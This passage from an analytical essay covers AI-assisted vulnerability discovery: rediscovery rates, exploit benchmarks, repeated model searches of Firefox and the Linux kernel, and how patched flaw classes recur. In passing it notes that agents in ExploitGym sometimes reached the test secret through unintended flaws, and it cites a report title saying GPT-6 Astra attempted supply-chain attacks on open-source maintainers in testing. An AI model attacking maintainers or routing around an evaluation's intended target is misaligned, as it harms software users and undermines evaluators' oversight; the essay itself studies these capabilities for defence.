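For example, if the public attacks do nine times as much harm as the secret ones, p_r has to be above 90%. Rescorla deliberately favoured publication in this calculation by assuming that attackers make every rediscovery.

The chance of rediscovery can't exceed the share of all flaws that people ever find. If a program has an enormous stock of flaws, most will stay hidden. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that stocks were shrinking. In the simplest model he used, the rate of discovery at time t is N·b·e^(−bt), where N is the original number of flaws and b sets how quickly people find them, so the rate should fall as the stock shrinks. He found no convincing fall in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0, three of the four operating systems he studied. The rate did fall for the fourth, Red Hat 6.2, but other things might have caused that. The data were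 consistent with a constant rate but not enough to prove it.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* did find a fall in the rate at which flaws were reported. The dates in Rescorla's database often made flaws look newer than they were, so Ozment and Schechter used the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, to work out by hand when each flaw had entered the code. People reported 58 of the flaws already present in the May 1998 version in the first half of the next seven and a half years, and 28 in the second half. According to the one statistical model that fitted the data well, 67.6% of these flaws had been found by the end, which would leave about 40 still in the code.

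The decline was slow. Half of the reported old flaws took more than two and a half years to find. The last version studied was still mostly old code, with 61% of its lines unchanged since 1998, and 62% of all the flaws reported during the study had been there from the start.

Ozment and Schechter didn't know how many people had been searching OpenBSD, or how hard. If interest faded, reports would fall even with as many flaws left as before. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that, in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore partly reflect a shortage of people.

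Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if even OpenBSD's developers couldn't reduce the stock of flaws, less careful developers presumably couldn't either. But the stock did seem to shrink, so their result doesn't show whether the same happens in ordinary software. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both, but saw no clear sign that developers were writing safer code than before. This supports Holley's hope for old code in well-maintained programs but is less encouraging about new code.

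### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla had to reason about rediscovery with little direct evidence. In 2005, Andy Ozment made one of the first estimates of the rediscovery rate, just under 8%, from Microsoft bulletins that credited more than one finder. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used over 2,600 flaws and put the overall rate at 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

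Their first version put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher. Some of the supposed duplicates in Chrome's database came from Google's own fuzzing system, and others were repeat reports by one person. For the revision, they checked the records by hand and counted a duplicate only when two different parties had reported the flaw.

Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a secret stock each year and that a secret flaw lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes public. Herr and colleagues counted cases where two people reported the same flaw to its vendor, while the RAND study could count a rediscovery only if the other finder made the flaw public. Because the studies measured different things, neither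 refutes the other. Both would miss a flaw that two spy agencies each kept secret, so the true rates are probably higher.

By Rescorla's formula, publishing a flaw at a rate of 12.7% is worthwhile only if secret attacks would do about seven times as much harm as public ones. At a rate of 50%, equal harm would be enough.

Shared AI tools could well raise the rate at which people find the same flaws. Rescorla assumed that different researchers look at different parts of a program, so their finds are mostly independent. That is less plausible when thousands of people give the same code to the same few models, because they will tend to miss the same flaws and search the same places. Böhme and Falk's result shows how little effort it takes to find the same flaws again with the same tool, although they studied fuzzers, and a language model doesn't pick inputs at random. Two runs of a model might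 also examine different parts of a large program, and people with their own expertise can steer it away from what everyone else finds. The 2017 estimates predate these tools, so they are better read as a lower bound on the future rate.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An ordinary fuzzer finds flaws by watching for crashes, so it will overlook a missing permission check, which doesn't cause a crash, even after a trillion inputs. In Böhme and Falk's formula, such a flaw has a pᵢ of zero, so adding machines doesn't help. A model that reads the code and works out what it is supposed to do can have a realistic chance of finding that flaw. It can also help find rare crashes by reasoning backwards from a suspicious line to the kind of input that would reach it.

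Years of fuzzing therefore don't guarantee that a program has little left for AI to find. GitHub has pointed out that some projects long enrolled in OSS-Fuzz still contain vulnerabilities. A new model may find a burst of flaws, then progressively fewer. We can't tell from fuzzing whether each later model will bring another burst or mostly repeat earlier finds. Repeated searches of Firefox are a better test. New models also arrive faster than major advances in fuzzing did. AFL came more than twenty years after Miller's class project, while Mozilla went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview within two Firefox releases. Developers may still be repairing one model's finds when the next model arrives.

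The history of fuzzing best supports the view that the outcome depends on who searches first, provided that the defender also repairs first. Holley's view fits the evidence for a fixed body of code searched with a fixed tool, but the fuzzing record includes no large, changing program in which every tool has stopped finding flaws. The kernel's growing queue supports the officials who worry about repair, though tripling in six years is still some way from a collapse. Hutchins's doubts about flaw counts are harder to test here, because fuzzing projects record the bugs they find and fix but rarely whether an attacker would have used them.

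## What each new model finds: benchmarks and repeated searches of the same code

Two newer kinds of evidence can show how much each new AI model adds to the last one's findings, which fuzzing can't. Researchers have built benchmarks to test and score every model on the same problems, and a few software makers have had one model after another search the same program. Benchmarks make it easier to compare models, while repeated searches are messier but closer to what defenders do.

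### Tests built from old flaws

Most benchmarks use flaws that somebody has already found and fixed, because the researchers then know what a right answer looks like. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 memory-safety flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in 188 open-source projects. An agent gets the code from just before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The agent succeeds if a memory checker reports an error when the input is run on the old version and none when it is run on the repaired one. According to an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, human experts take about five hours to write such an input from a public report.

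In 2025 the best agents succeeded on the test about a fifth of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, and GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting. In June 2026 OpenAI reported scores on the same test of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained for security work, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*.

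Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave AI agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and two hours to turn that input into a working exploit. Of the flaws, 520 came from ordinary programs, 193 from the Linux kernel and 185 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The researchers hid a secret on each test machine where an agent could read it only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. The agent had to hand over the secret, and a second AI agent then checked that it had used the intended flaw. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, one such judge agreed with the experts every time and another agreed 56 times.

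With the usual protections in the target software switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, or 17.5%, and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, up from 54 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. But Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only seven, down from 15 for Opus 4.6. In its recorded runs, Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was unusable and stopped. When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past the second hour.

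In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of its GPT-6 Astra model, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1% (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). Comparing 48.5% with Mythos Preview's 17.5% would wrongly suggest that models became almost three times as good in six months, as the scores OpenAI published in between show. The security firm Penligent reprinted some of those scores.

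| Tests run by | Month in 2026 | Scores published together |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym's builders | May | GPT-5.5 13.4%, Mythos Preview 17.5% |
| OpenAI | June | GPT-5.5 25.95%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5% |
| OpenAI | September | GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% |
| OpenAI | November | GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, GPT-6 Cyber 48.5% |

GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled between May and June although the model was the same, so OpenAI must have tested it differently. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% in November, below its predecessor's 39.5% in June, although The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that the newer model had beaten the older one on the same test. OpenAI seems to have changed its set-up again by November. Only scores from the same row are safe to compare. In the row they share, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 50% more flaws than the model before it, which is a large gain for one generation.

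Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, objected that pass-or-fail scores don't show where a model gets stuck. They took 41 known V8 flaws, left all of the engine's protections on, and gave each model the official fix as a guide. They divided the work into 16 steps, each checked automatically, from reaching the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice. Each model had three attempts of up to 300 turns, and its best results counted. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code almost every time, and the stronger ones often made it crash, but none completed the final step in the standard test. Mythos Preview completed it on 18 of the 41 flaws, at an average cost of about $204 an attempt. OpenAI has since reported ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but its runs may differ from the original ones, as they did on ExploitGym.

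The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tracked more models for longer, testing over 30 in two years. Success on apprentice-level security tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in that time, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). Those tasks are much easier than finding a new flaw in a browser, so the trend is better evidence of how widely basic skill has spread than of what the best models can do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* also warns that security benchmarks share no common scale. A model that scores 85% on CyberGym and 40% on ExploitGym isn't twice as good at one as at the other.

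### What a high score leaves out

A model might do well on old flaws because it has read about them. Fixes, bug reports and sometimes whole exploits are public, and some of that material ends up in training data. Wang and colleagues checked for this in CyberGym by comparing models' results on older flaws with their results on 139 recent ones. They found no strong effect, but they tested models from 2025.

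OpenAI's check on GPT-6 Astra gave a different result. OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these, down from 100% on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI chose only high-severity flaws and the new ones may be harder. Even so, the 100% score did not mean that Astra could exploit every V8 flaw. Astra, the newer model, still scored more than three times as high as Sol on the new flaws. On the old ones, Sol's score was too close to the maximum for such a large gap to show.

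A larger problem is that these tests tell the model what the flaw is. ExploitBench also supplies the fix, faulty and repaired copies of the program, and debugging tools, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. An attacker who has just read a patch is in a similar position, so the scores are direct evidence of how dangerous the patch gap is. They are weaker evidence of how well a model finds unknown flaws, because it then has to decide where to look and when to give up. A model that is better at one of these skills can be worse at the other. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits but worse at open-ended searches of a codebase, according to The Hacker News.

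During these tests, some agents also found flaws they had not been given. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret 210 times but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them. For Mythos Preview, the figures were 226 and 157. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it concluded that the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Some of these other flaws may already have been known, since the software was an old version, so the researchers left them out of the main score. CyberGym produced firmer evidence of discovery. Its agents found 34 previously unreported flaws, partly during the benchmark and partly in a separate search of 431 projects, as well as 18 old fixes that were incomplete.

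Newer tests try to cover more of the work of finding and fixing flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 920 flaws, in which the agent has to discover a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The security lab Irregular makes its FrontierCyber suite less like an exercise by using ordinary commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared attack routes, as its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains. In such tests, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of products but had no success against fully hardened targets, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

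Standard defences also stopped most of the attacks. ExploitGym retested the flaws that each model had exploited with these defences switched back on, and Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The defences, which include shuffling the addresses where a program keeps its data, don't remove any flaws, so a count of flaws can overstate what an attacker could do with them. Even with the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited many more flaws than the older models did. GPT-5.4 exploited three, and the two other Claude models in the test, one from before Mythos Preview and one from after, exploited none.

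ExploitGym also gives a rough estimate of how often a defender using one model would already have found the flaws that an attacker could exploit with another. The value of early access depends on this overlap. Mythos Preview succeeded on 91 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited, so a defender who had used it first would have covered about three-quarters of what a GPT-5.5 user could attack. The overlap could well be smaller when both sides have to search a large program for unknown flaws, because they might look in different places.

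### Firefox, one model after another

Firefox has the best public record of repeated AI searches. Mozilla had tried models as early as GPT-4 on its code, but they raised too many false alarms to use widely. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026). In Firefox 150, Mozilla then fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, of which it rated 180 high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026).

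The monthly totals rose just as abruptly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* charts 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, then 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders reported 41 of the April flaws. Besides the 271, Mozilla's own staff found 111 more. About a third of those came from Mythos Preview and were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models, and a third came from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for a little over 300 of the 423.

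Those figures also imply that outsiders and older methods together produced nearly 80 fixes in April, around three times the normal monthly total. Some of the outsiders were probably using AI models. Mozilla may also have done more of its ordinary work than usual, since over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

It is hard to say how much of the jump came from the model. Mozilla credits both stronger models and better harnesses. After fixing the flaws from Anthropic's first reports in February, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system and tried it with Opus 4.6, which found many more unknown flaws. It then spread the work over many machines and connected it to its engineers' process for sorting and fixing bugs. All this was already running when Mythos Preview arrived, so the increase from 22 flaws to 271 reflects a new model, a new harness, more computing and probably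 more time. Mozilla hasn't published how many flaws Opus 4.6 would have found under the same conditions, so the model's effect can't be separated from the rest.

ExploitBench offers a partial substitute, because Lee and Brumley varied the harness while keeping the flaws the same. With a plain harness, GPT-5.5 gained some control over V8's memory on 13 flaws. With OpenAI's own coding tool, it did so on 20, and for one flaw it managed to run its own code. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws with the plain harness. On this test, changing the model mattered much more than changing the harness. The same harness change can also help one model and hurt another. When Lee and Brumley had the harness prompt models that seemed stuck or were running out of turns, GPT-5.5 went from 13 flaws to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended early. Mozilla found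 it trivial to swap models once its system worked, but a team that tuned its harness closely to one model might find it harder.

Some of the flaws were certainly old. A dozen reports that Mozilla made public early include one flaw that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. Fuzzers had missed a third flaw for years, even though a very small web page could trigger it. Mozilla admits that it chose these reports somewhat arbitrarily, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 271 was old. There is even less evidence about the age of the November finds. Developers kept changing Firefox between April and November, so some of the 81 flaws may be in code that Mythos Preview never searched.

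Mozilla gives a high rating to any flaw that normal browsing could trigger and that causes a dangerous kind of memory error. It generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could really use the flaw, because it prefers to spend the time on repairs. Most such flaws wouldn't be enough to take over the browser on their own, because the attacker would still be inside the sandbox. Several of the published reports concern the sandbox itself, and for these the model could assume that an attacker had already taken over the process inside it. All 271 flaws were therefore worth repairing, but they amount to far fewer complete ways into someone's computer. Ratings can also change. Besides finding 81 new flaws, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known ones were more serious than people had thought, according to Bot Mutiny.

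Mozilla has changed how it lists flaws in public advisories, which makes it harder to follow the series through them. In Firefox 150 it grouped 316 internally found flaws, including Mythos Preview's, under three CVE numbers. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw its own people find, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explained in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). Under the new rule, the same release could have produced about a hundred times as many entries with no difference in the browser. The change doesn't affect the figures of 22, 271 and 81, which all count individual flaws.

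### What the models couldn't break

When Mozilla looked at where the models had failed, it found many attempts in the harness's logs to escape the sandbox by tampering with shared JavaScript objects in the more privileged part of Firefox. Researchers had escaped this way several times in earlier years, and Mozilla had changed the design so that nobody can alter those objects by default, instead of fixing each report separately.

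This is modest evidence, since it comes from one company's reading of its own logs, and a stronger model might find a way around the change. But it fits what happened when the ExploitGym researchers switched the defences back on. It also supports Aggarwal and Singh's advice to treat a cluster of similar flaws as a fault in the design. The models found hundreds of individual mistakes that years of fuzzing and expert review had missed. They did much worse where Mozilla had changed the design to make a whole kind of mistake harmless, and such a change keeps working even if developers keep making the mistake.

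### Is Firefox running out of flaws?

Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity flaws, while GPT-6 Cyber, which came out half a year later, found only 81. Holley would predict this drop. Mozilla had kept scanning with other models in the meantime, so many of the flaws GPT-6 Cyber might have found had presumably been fixed already.

Aggarwal and Singh's formula gives an idea of how far that reasoning can go. With a first catch of 180 and a second of 81, it puts the original number of high-severity flaws at

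180² / (180 − 81) ≈ 327

which would leave about 66 after both searches. Few people should believe that number. The formula assumes two equally thorough searches of code that hasn't changed. OpenAI's 81 came from what Riley calls an early research campaign, and if it was short or covered only part of the browser, far more than 66 flaws could remain. If GPT-6 Cyber searched more thoroughly than Mythos Preview, the formula errs in the other direction. Mozilla's repairs between the two searches made the second catch smaller, and its new code probably made it larger.

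If 14 flaws were almost a fifth of the high-severity ones that Mozilla fixed in 2025, the total for that year was somewhere in the seventies. A single campaign by an outside company found about as many, 81, in a browser that Mozilla had been searching intensively with AI since February. So even if the stock of undiscovered flaws is shrinking, it is still large enough for a new model to find many. Mozilla said after the Firefox 150 release that it hadn't yet found all of its old flaws, although it was pleased with the direction.

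Measuring depletion properly would require searching the repaired code again with the same model and harness, then running the next model on that same version. The repeat search would show how many flaws the old model had missed but could still find, and the new model's search would show how many the old model could not find. Mozilla is well placed to do this but has published no such experiment.

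### The Linux kernel, searched in one run

OpenAI has published something close to the last part of that experiment for the Linux kernel. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) described a system of AI agents that confirmed 948 flaws in a single run and drafted a patch for each. Any one of these flaws would let someone who can already run programs on a machine gain full control of it. Kovacs reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026) that the run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 a flaw.

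The model, GPT-6 Cyber, reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws in all and built working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny. GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 exploits with the same harness, so most of the nearly sixfold increase should be due to the model, unless OpenAI also let the newer one run for longer. This is the clearest sign so far that a new generation can exploit many flaws that the previous one couldn't. Part of the gain may be in exploiting flaws rather than finding them, since the comparison counts only working exploits.

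Mozilla fixed the flaws each model found in Firefox before the next model searched, so its counts depend on both the models' ability and how many flaws were left. The Linux figures compare what two models could find, but don't measure how many flaws would turn up after developers had fixed the 948. Both results can be right, because a stronger model can find far more flaws in a program that has many and still find fewer in one whose developers have just fixed hundreds.

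OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, but according to Riley, Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. The advance therefore seems to come mainly from the underlying generation of models and less from Cyber's special training. If so, AI companies won't be able to keep such abilities out of their general models just by skipping that training.

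The Linux result supports Aggarwal and Singh in the dispute over density. One AI run found 948 exploitable flaws even after developers had spent years fixing what Syzkaller found. Holley, who was writing about a browser, could fairly reply that the kernel is a different case. The kernel is also much closer to the software that most people depend on without knowing it.

People were already discussing about a third of the 948 flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Somebody had found those 300 or so before OpenAI's agents did, but the kernel the agents searched still contained them.

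## Why repaired kinds of flaw return: variants, incomplete fixes and missing backports

Known flaws can stay in the code, as those 300 or so did in the kernel. Even after developers fix a flaw, others like it often turn up because the patch was incomplete, variants remain, the fix was not backported, or new code repeats the mistake. Leaving these flaws in place gives the next model more to find.

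### Patches that cover one case

FreeType, a free library that draws text, had a flaw similar to the one in the image library described earlier. Some fonts contain small pictures, and in 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that a picture with a false size could make FreeType write past the end of a buffer. The developers added a check to reject oversized pictures, but it ran after the program had stored the width and height in fewer bits, which cut off part of any large value. A huge picture could therefore pass the check and still overflow the buffer. In 2020, Project Zero caught attackers using this flaw against Chrome users. FreeType's developers then moved the check earlier so that it tested the original numbers.

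In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone of Project Zero calls a patch correct if it leaves attackers no way to exploit the flaw, and comprehensive if it also fixes every variant (Stone, 2021). She writes that vendors often released patches that were neither and blocked only the route the reported attack had taken, and that outside researchers contributed to the problem by reporting flaws without checking how the patch worked or looking for related flaws.

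Attacks on Microsoft's Internet Explorer show how much work this can save an attacker. The browser's old script engine sometimes lost track of variables that a web page was still using and freed their memory. Attackers exploited four flaws of this kind within two years. Google attributed all four to the same group, which used the same method every time. Microsoft's September 2019 patch didn't stop the attack that had prompted it. A second patch in November did, and also fixed one variant, but by January 2020 the group was using another variant.

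### How often attackers used relatives of known flaws

Six of the 24 zero-days that attackers were caught using in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public. Stone doubted that anyone had exploited one of the six, a Firefox flaw. Dark Reading (2021) reported that vendors had also patched three of the 2020 zero-days badly. At least one of those three, a Windows flaw, is also among the six, so the counts can't be added together.

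The share was higher two years later. Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants among 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022. Stone counted 17 out of 41, or 41%, for the whole year (*The ups and downs of 0-days*, 2023). More than a fifth of the year's zero-days were variants of ones attackers had used in 2020 or 2021, so vendors had known for some time that attackers were interested in that kind of mistake.

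With so few cases, chance could account for the rise from 25% to 41%. The counts also cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers probably prefer variants because they are easier to find, so the share among all software flaws could be quite different. Google later counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*), but these totals don't show how many were variants. The 2022 figure is best used as a baseline from before AI models could do much of the work of finding flaws, when about two in five known zero-days resembled a flaw that somebody had already reported.

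### What a known fix gives the next searcher

Someone who starts from a fix knows what the mistake looks like and what kind of code to search. Google Project Zero (2024) gave this as a reason for having its AI agent, Big Sleep, look for variants of known flaws. Attackers kept exploiting variants that fuzzers weren't catching, and evidently found it worth their time to search for them by hand. The team thought the language models of 2024 were better suited to this task than to an open-ended search, because an earlier flaw gave them a definite idea to test.

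Big Sleep, which Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind, found its first such flaw in SQLite, a database engine that many other programs include. Both OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own tests had missed the memory-safety flaw. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Willison, 2024) says the agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. SC Media's *Google's Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite* adds that the flaw was in a development version and that the developers fixed it before release. The find showed that a model could catch a relative of an old flaw before it reached users, though a single case can't show how often the method works.

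By 2026 models could search a whole browser without such a hint, but researchers still used known flaws as starting points. *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) describes an increasingly common pattern in which someone announces a flaw found with AI, it gets a lot of attention, and other researchers use their own models to find a stream of similar ones. Attackers can do the same as soon as a fix is public, so developers need to search for variants before they release it. In open-source projects this means before anyone posts the patch on a public mailing list.

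### Fixed in the main code, missing from the release

Even a correct and comprehensive fix doesn't protect users whose version lacks it. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviewed a researcher at Orca Security who looks for what he calls backport gaps, where an open-source project's maintainers have fixed a flaw in the main code but never copied the fix to the latest release. People who download the release still get the flaw, and an attacker can read about it in the project's public history.

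Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security problem, because most of the changes cited a security advisory by number. But they hadn't backported the fixes to all the versions they still supported. Only the maintainers know which versions those are, so backporting is largely done by hand, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects had a label meant to trigger an automatic backport, but either nobody applied it or it didn't work when they did.

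Nisimi said in conversation that his results were "in the thousands". He works for a company that sells security products, and the figure doesn't show how many of the gaps are serious or how many people run the affected releases. But backport gaps should be the easiest of these problems to solve, since somebody has already found the flaw and written the repair. A stronger model helps attackers find the gaps but doesn't make the flaws harder to fix. Maintainers could compare their own releases with their main code, using the same kind of search that Nisimi runs from outside.

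### Copy Fail and its relatives

The Linux kernel had several of these problems in under a month in spring 2026. To save time, the kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory. It also lets some of its parts work directly on those shared copies instead of making new ones, which is called zero-copy. This is safe only if no part writes to a copy it was supposed only to read. If one does, a user with read-only access to a file can change the version that other programs see, though not the file on disk, and can use this to take full control of the machine.

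| Public from | Flaw | Relation to earlier flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Copy Fail | Same kind of mistake as Dirty Pipe (2022), in the cryptography code |
| 7 May | Dirty Frag | Two variants in the networking code |
| 13 May | Fragnesia | Older mistake that a Dirty Frag patch made usable |
| 23 May | DirtyClone | Route through the networking code that earlier patches had left open |

HotHardware's *New Dirty-Frag Exploit Targets Linux Kernel* quotes the people who found Dirty Frag as writing that "Copy Fail was the motivation for starting this research". One of them, Hyunwoo Kim, told The Hacker News (2026) readers much the same in a public write-up, which places Dirty Frag in the same class as Copy Fail and Dirty Pipe. Kim and a second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, were both looking for flaws related to Copy Fail. Kim reported the Dirty Frag flaws to the kernel's maintainers by 30 April,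 a day after Copy Fail became public. Chen also reported the problem on 30 April, according to Rice.

Many administrators had protected themselves from Copy Fail by switching off the part of the cryptography code that contained it. The University of Cologne warned its users in *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* that this didn't stop Dirty Frag, because the new flaws were in a different part of the kernel.

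A Dirty Frag patch of 5 May "accidentally activated" the Fragnesia flaw, according to Kim's analysis, which Solar Designer (2026) passed on in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. Rice explains that the underlying mistake had been in the networking code for a long time, but attackers couldn't use it until the patch opened a way to reach it. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* reports that William Bowling of the security firm Zellic found the flaw with the company's AI auditing tool. Kim also warned that the first patch proposed for Fragnesia missed other routes to the same problem.

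The networking code has a rule that should have prevented these flaws. When a function moves data from one packet to another, it must also pass on a marker showing that the memory is shared, so that later code makes a copy before writing. Several functions dropped the marker. On 16 May Kim proposed a patch for the remaining functions that move data this way. Three days later the security firm JFrog, working independently, found that attackers could exploit one of them. Developers merged a combined fix on 21 May, and JFrog published its account of DirtyClone in June. In *DirtyClone*, Paganini (2026) thinks more related flaws probably remain, because checking every such function is a large job that nobody has finished.

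Rice counts another flaw, PinTheft, as part of the same family and writes that all of them come from changing shared data without checking. But by his own description, PinTheft arises because the kernel loses track of who owns a piece of memory, so its connection to the others is looser. The number of variants a flaw has depends on how broadly one describes the mistake, so different researchers' counts are hard to compare. The description also affects how widely a developer will look for others.

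Some users were protected from Fragnesia, a Linux kernel flaw, before it was announced. They had switched off the networking modules affected by an earlier flaw, Dirty Frag, instead of relying on its patch, and Fragnesia was in the same modules, according to Canonical's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026). Not everyone could do this, because switching off the modules also disabled a form of encryption that many companies use to connect their offices. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, later released one update that fixed both flaws.

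### Why a wider repair saves so much work

Kim's May patch already covered the function that JFrog later reported. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out how much time such wider repairs can save. They were studying attacks on AI systems, where many differently worded prompts can exploit the same weakness, so their result applies to software flaws only by analogy.

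Suppose a program has N flaws, which fall into m groups of equal size. Each round of searching lands on one of the original N flaws at random, and the round is wasted if developers have already fixed that one. When k flaws remain, the chance of landing on one of them is k/N, so the next useful find takes N/k rounds on average. If each repair fixes a single flaw, adding up all the waits gives the expected number of rounds until none is left:

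N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

If each repair instead clears the whole group that the flaw belongs to, the same reasoning applies to the m groups:

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

With 1,000 flaws in 50 groups of 20, fixing them one at a time takes about 7,485 rounds, while fixing them by group takes about 225, or 33 times fewer. The saving is more than 20-fold, even though each repair covers only 20 flaws, because of the end of the search. Finding the last single flaw takes 1,000 rounds on average, while finding the last group takes only 50. Developers also write 50 repairs instead of 1,000, so a group repair could take up to 20 times as much work as a single fix without increasing the total.

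This works only if every remaining group has some chance of being found. A large group that the search seldom reaches can survive for a very long time, like the missing permission checks that a fuzzer never notices. The simple formula also assumes that a repair clears its group, but Majumdar and Chavan show that if a repair succeeds only half the time, the expected number of rounds in the example doubles to 450, still far below 7,485.

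Their other assumption, that later updates do not undo earlier protection, is harder to satisfy. The Dirty Frag patch broke something like this rule by making an old mistake exploitable. Developers therefore need to test each repair against past attacks and check what else it makes reachable. AI-written patches need the same testing because they fail in some of the same ways.

The formula also leaves out new code. When Majumdar and Chavan let the set of possible attacks grow forever, defenders could eventually cover any particular attack but might never cover all of them at once. This limits Holley's hope when a browser or kernel keeps growing, because developers may be able to remove every flaw that exists today and still always have newer ones left.

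### Removing the whole kind

The broadest repair makes a kind of mistake impossible, or at least harmless. The kernel's developers did this for the cryptography code behind Copy Fail. In *crypto*, Biggers (2026) removed the zero-copy feature for two of its main uses, so the kernel now makes its own copy of the data before working on it. Programs that used the feature still run, only slightly slower. Biggers tested the change and found that it would have stopped Copy Fail. According to the new documentation, developers removed the feature because it was "a frequent source of vulnerabilities".

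Kernel developers had already tested this idea by accident in one version. Version 6.1 wasn't exposed to Copy Fail because it had lost the feature the year before, as Biggers pointed out in a comment titled *Poor coordination* (2026). Somebody had backported one part of a change but not the part it depended on.

Few programs used zero-copy in the cryptography code, so removing it caused little disruption. The networking code depends on it far more. In May, *fs/splice* (Falcato, 2026) proposed a setting that would stop people from using splice, the function that hands over these shared copies, on files they aren't allowed to change. Another developer, Mateusz Guzik, called this a half-measure that would help for a few weeks at best, until people pointed their models at another part of the kernel. Falcato replied that developers had known about the danger since 2022 and had seen three or four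 new flaws since. He doubted that they could make all the code that handles shared memory safe, even in a few years.

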